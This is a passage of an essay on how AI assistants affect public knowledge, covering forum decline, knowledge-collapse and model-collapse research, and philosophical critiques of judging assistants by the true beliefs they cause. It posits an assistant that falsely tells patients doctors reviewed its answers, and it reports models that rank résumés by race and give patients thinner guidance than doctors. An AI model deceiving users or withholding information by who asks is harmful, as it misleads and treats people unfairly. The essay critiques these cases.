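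Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which questions disappeared. The share of basic questions among those about the programming language Python fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. Easier questions declined mostly in topics that the site already covered well. Another beginner's question about loops adds little to public knowledge, so measuring the loss by the raw count of questions probably overstates it. People also kept asking about new subjects. For example, the share of questions about OpenAI's own programming interface grew to about 19 times its earlier level.

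But the share of advanced questions can rise while their number falls. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, people also asked fewer advanced ones, whose answers other programmers are least likely to find elsewhere.

A smaller sister site for Ethereum blockchain developers shows how hard it is to separate the effect of assistants from other causes of decline. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the site's questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the share of accepted answers from its most established members had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, so the site was losing its experts before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

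Kallel and El Louadi add that some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. The programmer still gets her answer there, but nobody else can find it, so its fecundity is lower than it would be on a public site.

### Two models of knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models what happens when AI makes common knowledge easy to get but rare knowledge stays hard to get. He represents the truth about a subject as a bell curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something. Those who do can draw at random from the whole curve, as when someone reads a book or visits an archive. Or, with less effort, they can draw from an AI system that covers only the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average (about 55% of a normal bell curve).

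The 100 most recent draws form the public's view of the subject. People earn more if their draw moves that view closer to the truth, so they can earn more from rare knowledge when it is scarce. But they learn this only gradually, from the results of earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that the public's view includes everything there is to know.

Peterson measures how far the picture is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations the distance is 0.09 if the AI system costs as much as the traditional method, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is half the price.

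These results depend heavily on what the AI system leaves out. If it omits only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average, about 5% of a normal curve, the effect is minimal. Today's assistants may be closer to that case, since they can search the web and have become much better at answering obscure questions, though their answers still tend to resemble one another. The results also depend on the new generations, without which the tails get thinner but the problem does not keep growing.

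*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes the danger that people stop making the effort to learn. In its model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowing the symptoms doesn't help a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. When a doctor works through a hard case, she learns about her patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. She ignores that second benefit when deciding how hard to work, because it goes almost entirely to others.

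The AI system gives her advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge. The better its advice, the less reason she has to work the case out herself. Meanwhile, general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

next stock = 1 / (1/(stock + contributions) + change in the world)

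Suppose the stock of general knowledge is 4, people's efforts add 1, and the change in the world is 0.05. The next stock is 1/(1/5 + 0.05), which is 4 again. If AI advice leads people to add only 0.5, the stock drops to 3.7 in the next period, and it would eventually settle at about 2.9 if contributions stayed at 0.5. But effort is less useful when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so contributions fall further and the stock shrinks more.

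Whether the stock keeps shrinking depends on the elasticity of effort, or how strongly people's effort responds to a change in its rewards. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock settles at a lower level but does not disappear. If it is above 4, a stock that starts too low shrinks toward zero, and once the AI system's advice is accurate enough, the stock shrinks toward zero wherever it starts.

An elasticity of 4 is very high. If the reward for extra effort halved, people would put in only a sixteenth as much effort (0.5⁴). That seems unlikely for doctors, who have to complete years of training whatever AI can do, but somewhat more plausible for volunteers on a forum. The threshold for collapse is lower if contributions shrink faster than effort. If halving effort cuts contributions to a quarter, for example, an elasticity above 2 is enough.

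Even without a collapse, more accurate advice lowers the stock of general knowledge in the model, and past some level of accuracy people end up worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator deliberately make AI advice less precise. This would give people worse answers now to prevent a later loss that depends on a number they don't estimate. Better ways of sharing what people learn, however, always leave people better off in the model.

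Kallel and El Louadi object that people may put the effort they save into harder problems, and that the basic model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model lives alone, with no older people to pass on what they know. Both objections make a total collapse less likely, but the harm described in the model is still real, and people have little reason to consider it when they ask an assistant instead of a public forum.

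### Training on AI-written text

AI systems may also get worse by learning from text that other AI systems wrote. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model learns from 1,000 random documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions it. If none does, and the next model learns only from the first model's output, the next model can't learn the fact either.

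Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse and demonstrated it with a small language model. They trained each new generation of the model on the output of the one before. In an example that Peterson reproduces, they gave the model a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original version wrote about architecture, with some errors, but the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

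Developers can avoid this by continuing to use human text. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) notes that rare features of the data disappear when there is too little fresh human material, and that adding real or carefully selected data can keep training stable. AI-written text can also be useful if something other than the model checks it, such as a proof checker in mathematics. The best models show no obvious sign of collapse, since scores on tests of factual knowledge rose quickly in 2026, when the web already contained years of AI-written text. An average score could still hide the loss of some rare facts.

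Search tools can create a similar loop without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers narrow when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. Software that detects AI writing would not fully solve this, because people can present an AI's choices in their own words. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article around its list, an assistant that later finds her article may treat it as independent support for those choices.

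How quickly an AI system updates may matter too. Using a related model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a system that updates slowly can reliably improve what people learn across different settings, but one that updates too quickly can't.

Copying from AI raises an older problem called Rogers' paradox. Copying takes less effort than finding something out, but as more people copy, fewer check whether the information is still true, and the population may end up no better off than if everyone had learned alone. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people could also learn from an AI system. The paradox remained unless people went back to learning for themselves after a copied answer failed, which they can do only if they notice the failure.

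### Paying for new knowledge

The most direct remedy is for AI companies to pay their sources. OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024, and Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Google is also running licensing pilots and payment tests with publishers, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In the example of the town newspaper, payments would only have to keep more than two-thirds of the reporting going, even if they didn't replace all the lost income.

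However, payments may not reach the people who produce the knowledge. Stack Overflow, for example, signs the deals for answers that volunteers write. A small newspaper also has less to offer than a publisher with a huge archive, though it may be the only source on its town. Refusing access is a weak threat, since Zhao found that large publishers lost traffic after blocking AI companies' crawlers.

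Publishers are also looking for income that depends less on search, from newsletters, events and other products. Subscriptions can pay for reporting, but a paywall means that fewer people, and perhaps no assistants, will read it. Donations and public money avoid that problem, as Wikipedia and the BBC show, but it is unclear whether they could grow fast enough to replace the income local newspapers lose.

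AI systems can also add to general knowledge, as their recent mathematical proofs show. When Acemoglu and colleagues include this in their model, the stock of general knowledge can't fall to zero. In the numerical example above, an AI system that contributed 0.5 would exactly replace what people stopped contributing, and the stock would stay at 4.

Local reporting is harder to replace. An AI system could cheaply transcribe recordings of council meetings, which might let one reporter cover three towns. But she would still have to ask a council member why he changed his vote.

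## Whether true belief is the right standard

It makes sense to grade AI assistants by the true beliefs they cause only if three premises hold:

- An information institution is valuable, as far as knowledge is concerned, for the true beliefs it causes.
- Evaluators can tell which beliefs are true without first settling every dispute.
- Gains and losses in true belief can be added up across people and subjects.

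Philosophers have argued about these premises since Goldman published his theory as a book in 1999. *On Alvin Goldman's knowledge in a social world* (2000), a journal issue devoted to responses, includes papers on rationality, feminist epistemology and the value of truth. AI assistants have made some of the old objections more pressing.

### Understanding and reasons

Suppose two gardeners want to know when to water their tomatoes. One asks an assistant, which tells him to water in the morning. The other reads several web pages and learns that leaves that stay wet overnight are prone to fungal disease, so she concludes that she should water in the morning. Both now have the same true belief about when to water, but only the second can work out that the time matters less if her hose wets only the soil.

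*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, that tested whether assistants leave people in the first gardener's position. The first experiment had 1,104 participants and was about planting a vegetable garden, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. Across the experiments, people who learned from a language model's summary developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same.

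infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants reported how much they had learned, which alone would be weak evidence, and also wrote advice based on what they had learned. Another 1,501 people rated this advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

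Adding links did not solve the problem. Melumad wrote in ScienceAlert that in one experiment, people used a version of GPT that showed live web links beside its summaries. Once they had the summary, they had little motivation to open the sources, and they still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary Google. Links may help a reader who already doubts an answer, but they apparently don't make people curious.

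The effect could be smaller outside the laboratory. PsyPost notes that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that the topics may not have mattered much to them. Someone trying to save their own tomato plants has more reason to ask a follow-up question. People using language models also spent less time on the task, and they could have used the time they saved to learn about something else.

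A veritist can reply that the experiments show a fault in narrow tests, since "why" and "what if" questions have true answers too. If researchers asked the two gardeners ten questions about watering instead of one, the second gardener would get more of them right, and Goldman's formula would give her the higher score. This reply seems to answer most of the objection, but it works less well for practical skill, because a person can believe every true sentence about kneading dough and still bake a bad loaf.

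Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a belief from a reliable source has some justification, but that a person has full knowledge only if she grasps the reasons for it. An assistant passes on conclusions whose reasons other people worked out. The more reliable it becomes, the less incentive its users have to understand those reasons, so higher accuracy could worsen their lack of understanding. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting condition "Epistemia," in which people feel that they know something without having judged it for themselves.

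But people have always taken most things on trust. Hardly anyone who believes that the earth circles the sun could give the evidence for it. Hila allows for this by asking people to understand the reasons in their own fields and, where they can't, to keep checking whether their sources are reliable. A doctor should understand why a treatment works but can take the bus times on trust. This division is reasonable, and it limits the objection to experts and students, who need reasons for their work.

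### Loss of skill

If people stop practicing a skill because an assistant does the work, they may lose it. The evidence so far is mixed and mostly about students.

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students researched a scientific question with less mental effort but also less depth when they used a language model instead of a search engine. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites an experiment in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than students who studied in the usual way. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, people who wrote essays with a language model were worse at quoting them minutes later than people who had used a search engine or no tool. This doesn't show that they had become worse at writing, because people naturally have trouble quoting sentences they did not write.

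Other studies, however, found benefits. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025, which generally found that language models helped students acquire knowledge. They also found gains in higher-order reasoning, though one found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomized trials of personalized learning aids, with 955 participants. The aids raised scores on theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the researchers rated the certainty of this result very low, and they predicted that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88 standard deviations, which would mean anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

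These results may not conflict. A tutoring tool that makes a student answer questions gives her practice that she would miss by reading a finished summary. None of these studies followed people for long enough to show whether they lose a skill they once had. Marchal and colleagues warn that such losses could take years to appear.

Even if they do appear, a veritist may accept them. Suppose a tax adviser gets 80 of 100 questions right on her own and 90 with an assistant. After some years of relying on it, she would get only 60 right without it. If she has to work without it for a fraction x of the time, she gets this many right on average:

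90(1 − x) + 60x = 90 − 30x

This is more than 80 when x is below one third. By Goldman's standard, she should use the assistant if it is unavailable less than a third of the time.

The calculation changes if the 90 depends on her catching some of the assistant's mistakes. If her skill fades and the figure falls to 85, she averages 85 − 25x, and the assistant is worth using only if it is unavailable less than a fifth of the time. A veritist can therefore explain much of the value of independent judgment by its effects on later beliefs. Someone who thinks a person should be able to judge for herself, even if she never needs to, will still disagree with the veritist, and evidence about accuracy can't settle that dispute.

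### When ignorance is better

Suppose a man asks an assistant where his former partner has moved, and she doesn't want him to know. The assistant clearly should refuse, even though refusing would lower its power and a correct answer would raise it by giving him a true belief about something that interests him.

In 2009 Goldman accepted that such cases require a change to his theory. He gave the example of campaign donations, where keeping politicians ignorant could protect the public from corruption. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres had proposed that American donors pay through a blind trust, so that candidates could not verify who had given them money. Anyone could claim to have donated a fortune, but nobody could prove it, so candidates would find it hard to reward donors. The secret ballot had already made it difficult to buy votes for the same reason, since a buyer could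 no longer check how someone had voted.

A journalist's confidential source is different because ignorance there leads to more knowledge. Readers don't learn the source's name, but without the promise of secrecy they would not get the story. A veritist could count both effects and approve. Goldman considered limiting his field to cases like this but decided against it. He pointed out that even in such cases people usually want the knowledge for some further purpose, such as acting in the public interest, so he saw no good reason to exclude the donation plan.

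Goldman compared social epistemology to engineering. Most people want bridges to be as strong as possible, but a small country with hostile neighbors might want border bridges that hold trucks and collapse under tanks. An engineer can build either. He suggested that social epistemologists could likewise work out which practices would produce a desired pattern of knowledge and ignorance, and leave it to others to decide which pattern is desirable.

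If the desired pattern comes from outside the theory, true belief is only the most common goal and no longer the standard, which is a large concession. It seems simpler to keep true belief as the measure of how well a source informs people, and to admit that privacy or safety sometimes matters more. Either way, anyone grading an assistant should decide which questions it ought to refuse before counting its refusals against it. The company should not choose those questions alone, because it could excuse any refusal by listing enough of them.

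### Whether there are facts to measure

Social constructivists challenge the idea that evaluators can identify true beliefs. They hold that communities make facts instead of discovering them, as Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar argued about science. If this is right, an auditor who marks an assistant's answer as false is only reporting that her community believes something else.

Goldman replied that constructivists don't behave as if they believed this. They observe laboratories in minute detail and search historical records for the causes of scientific change, which makes sense only if they want an accurate account. Their view also has strange consequences. When researchers concluded that the pharaoh Ramses II had probably died of tuberculosis, Latour objected that this was impossible, because nobody discovered the bacillus until some 3,000 years later. Goldman imagined 273 biochemists who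 believed in a bacillus and 271 who doubted it. On the constructivist view, the bacillus would apparently exist. But if five more doubters who had been presumed dead turned up alive, the doubters would be the majority, and the bacillus would never have existed.

A more moderate relativist accepts that there are facts about bacteria but denies that there are facts about who is justified in believing what. On this view, Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine could each defend their rules of evidence only by using those same rules, and such circular reasoning is illegitimate. Goldman answered that calling circular reasoning illegitimate is itself a claim about what justifies what, so a relativist who denies that there are such facts is not entitled to make it.

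These are good arguments that some things are true whatever people think. They don't show that any particular panel of experts can recognize the truth or will be honest about what it finds.

### Who gets to certify the truth

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should be required to avoid "negligent falsehoods," statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators would first judge whether a statement was likely to be false, and then whether a system could reasonably have known that. To judge the second, they could, for example, check how similar systems answer the same question.

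Evaluators can't mark every statement simply true or false. For example, informed people disagree about whether minimum wage laws raise unemployment, and neither side is making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues would fault an assistant for stating either answer flatly, but would allow it to take a side if it made the uncertainty clear. They would even let it say that the earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They argue that people sometimes discover that a consensus is wrong, and that a ban on dissent would make such discoveries harder.

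An assistant can also help with a disputed question by answering easier ones accurately. It can report what surveys of economists have found about the minimum wage and summarize the main arguments, and evaluators can check both for accuracy. An assistant could still mislead by choosing only the facts that favor one side, as the persuasion experiments suggest. Evans and colleagues think users could reduce this bias by asking follow-up questions, but users would first have to suspect it.

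A veritist can grade an assistant on questions with known answers even if other questions remain in dispute. Her grade will then cover registration deadlines and drug doses but not the minimum wage, so she should not present it as an overall grade.

The danger is greater when evaluators have power over what AI systems may say. If a university wrongly gives an assistant a bad score, another university can publish a more accurate one, but if a regulator bans a true claim as false, every assistant has to stop making it. Evans and colleagues compare the worst version of their own proposal to the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They describe how it might happen without anyone planning it. A political party appoints sympathetic judges, who make partisan rulings. Later judges follow those rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the earlier judges certified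 as truthful, so the errors outlast the party.

Scoring can also turn into certification. A published score is only information, but it becomes a kind of license if a government refuses to buy any assistant that scores badly.

To reduce these risks, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators treat their judgments as provisional and base them on evidence instead of precedent. They see it as a warning sign if AI systems are not allowed to express an opinion even with caveats. They also consider having several evaluating bodies, though they note that this gives political interests more bodies to capture.

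Whether several bodies are safer than one depends on how they decide. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10% chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), while the chance that three or more are is about 0.9%. Five bodies are much safer than one if a majority has to agree before a claim counts as false, but more dangerous if any one of them can block a claim. They offer little protection if the same government appoints all five.

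Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the systems they judge. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions. That is no longer true in mathematics, although a computer can check a formal proof. In fields without such a check, penalizing claims that evaluators can't verify deprives users of whatever the system has correctly worked out, but accepting them lets the system assert anything evaluators can't check. Other AI systems could help, but they may make the same mistakes.

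### Trading one belief for another

Goldman's formula adds up everyone's beliefs, so a false belief is acceptable if it leads to enough true ones. The philosopher Selim Berker objected to such trades in 2013. In one of his examples, an atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organization only by coming to believe in God. Her evidence is against God's existence, but the grant would pay for research that would give her many true beliefs. Believing in God would be unreasonable even if it were useful. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it sacrifices one person for the benefit of others as if they were parts of a single person. Berker argued that theories like veritism make a similar mistake about beliefs.

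He also imagined someone who, whenever he considers a number, decides that it is not prime. This person would be right about 75 of the first 100 numbers and 92% of the first million, but nobody would say he had good grounds for any of these beliefs.

An assistant could do the same with rare diseases. If one user in 1,000 has a certain disease, an assistant that tells everyone they don't have it will be right 99.9% of the time. Suppose each of 1,000 users starts with a credence of 0.001 that she has the disease, and the assistant makes her certain that she doesn't. By Goldman's original formula, the 999 healthy users gain 0.001 each, or 0.999 in all, and the sick user loses 0.001, so the assistant appears useful. By the quadratic score, which is proper, the healthy users together gain about 0.001 and the sick user loses about 0.002, so the assistant is correctly judged to do slight harm.

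Judging assistants by whether they spread true beliefs doesn't rule out useful lies. Suppose an assistant falsely tells patients that doctors have reviewed its answers. This makes them trust it more, and each ends up with one extra false belief and five extra true ones. Even if a false belief counts three times as much as a true one, each patient has a net gain of two points. Someone who looks only at results should approve, even though the company has deceived its users.

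A veritist could reply that Berker was writing about whether a belief is reasonable, while Goldman was evaluating institutions, which constantly have to make trade-offs. Nobody objects if the editors of an encyclopedia correct ten articles and leave an eleventh for later. This is a good defense of choosing where to spend effort, but not of lying. The veritist could add that people would eventually discover the lie and stop trusting the assistant. That may be true, but the lie seems wrong even if nobody ever discovers it.

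The better response is to limit what an institution may do to produce true beliefs. Evans and colleagues' rule does this because it judges a statement by whether it is likely to be false, not by its effects. An assistant that followed the rule could not say that a medical review had taken place when it hadn't, however much users would learn as a result.

### Whose knowledge counts

An average can also hide whose knowledge a system ignores. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described how prejudice about who a speaker is can lead people to give her less credibility than she deserves, or not to ask her at all.

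Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, see a similar pattern in software that ranks job applicants. They describe Wilson and Caliskan's audit of three models, which used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions and changed only the applicants' names. The models favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons by race. They favored white men's names over Black men's names in all 27 comparisons between those groups.

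Someone who counts only true beliefs can easily overlook unfair treatment. Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant are equally qualified, and a recruiter has time to read about only one. She forms the same number of true beliefs whichever résumé the model puts first. If the model always puts the white applicant first, she may never believe anything false, but she never considers the Black applicant's qualifications.

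A veritist can answer part of this complaint. When prejudice keeps the recruiter from seeing which applicant is better, the recruiter is wrong about whom to hire, and a count of true beliefs would include that error. Publishing separate results for different groups also reveals differences that an average hides. But when the applicants are equally good, the harm is unfairness rather than ignorance, and a measure of knowledge will not detect it.

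In other cases the two standards agree. Karnatak and colleagues describe IatroBench, a test that presented the same 22 medical problems as coming from either a patient or a doctor. The five models compared gave more complete guidance to the supposed doctors. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on reducing a drug dose safely, while a patient with the same problem got a generic suggestion to seek help. This treats the patient as less entitled to know and leaves her with fewer true beliefs. An ordinary evaluation might have missed the problem, since an automated judge found no such harm in 73% of the answers that a physician rated as harmful for what they left out.

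### Rival standards for AI

Three works from 2026 propose judging AI by something broader than the true beliefs it causes.

Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to be trustworthy, by which they mean competent, falsifiable and virtuous in behavior. A competent system can tell established fact from speculation. It also updates related beliefs, such as those about the Church's views when it learns that there is a new pope. A falsifiable system explains how it reached a conclusion and what would prove it wrong. A virtuous one is truthful, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its views when the evidence changes. They also think assistants should sometimes help people reason instead of reasoning for them, for example by asking a student what she thinks of her essay's structure before offering to write it.

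Karnatak and colleagues ask when a person has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer. They require a system to communicate its limits, to let users inspect and challenge its answers, and to treat users as people whose own knowledge counts. Doing very well on one of these conditions can't make up for failing another. Goldman's formula has no such minimums, so more accuracy can always make up for less openness.

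*AI Virtue* (Liu, 2026) examined the words that 553 journal articles about AI use to praise or criticize knowledge, such as "accurate" and "creative." Liu cites a philosopher's list of 17 values that knowledge can have. True belief is only one of them, and others include understanding, coherence and wisdom. People took centuries to develop ways of trusting written documents, and Liu expects AI to lead to values that nobody has named yet.

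These standards lead to different verdicts from veritism in several cases.

| Case | Veritism | A rival verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons or sources | Excellent | Not trustworthy (Marchal and colleagues), and users lack grounds to rely on it (Karnatak and colleagues) |
| A true answer cites a real page that doesn't support it | A gain, if the reader believes the answer | A failure, because the reader can't verify the claim (Karnatak and colleagues) |
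| An assistant writes a student's essay, and she remembers the facts | A gain | Worse than helping her think it through (Marchal and colleagues) |
| A careful, candid assistant has hardly any users | Little value so far | Trustworthy all the same (Marchal and colleagues) |
| A model always ranks white applicants above equally qualified Black ones | No loss, if the recruiter believes nothing false | An injustice (Karnatak and colleagues) |
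| A model invents a story to fill a gap in the historical record | A loss, if anyone believes it | Possibly valuable as storytelling (Liu) |

The rival verdict on the job applicants seems right. The verdict on the last case depends on what the user wanted. An invented story might help a novelist, but a historian who believes it has been misled. Liu's approach helps us notice what a count of true beliefs leaves out, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of two assistants is better.

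The first case is harder. Suppose the alternative to the silent assistant is one that is right 90% of the time and cites its sources. Even if users check every answer and correct eight of the ten errors it makes per 100 questions, they end up with 98 true beliefs, compared with 99 from the silent assistant, so a veritist should choose the silent one. Karnatak and colleagues would say that its users have no good grounds for believing it. But if independent testers had confirmed the silent assistant's 99% accuracy on similar questions, and users knew this, they would have good grounds without seeing any reasons.

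No assistant has a guarantee like that for every kind of question, so users often need to inspect answers. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study of three legal research tools in which between 17% and 33% of responses contained invented or misused sources. A lawyer can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but checking whether a real case supports a claim means reading it and working out what the court decided, which may take as long as doing the research herself.

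AI systems can also meet rival standards without helping their users. Marchal and colleagues point out that an AI system's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that people sometimes trust a system too much merely because it offers one. Admitting ignorance can also backfire. Karnatak and colleagues describe an assistant, AVA-AI, that declined 40% to 70% of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on. Users took the refusals as a sign that it was not very capable. After it had more than 4,000 reports and declined fewer than 10% of questions, they began to read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was weak. Testing only the assistant's behavior would not have revealed this change in how users understood its refusals.

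How much reasons matter also depends on the job. A traveler who wants to know when the last train leaves doesn't need them. A judge has to explain her ruling so that the losing side can appeal, so an assistant that was right 99% of the time but never said why would leave her with most of the work still to do.
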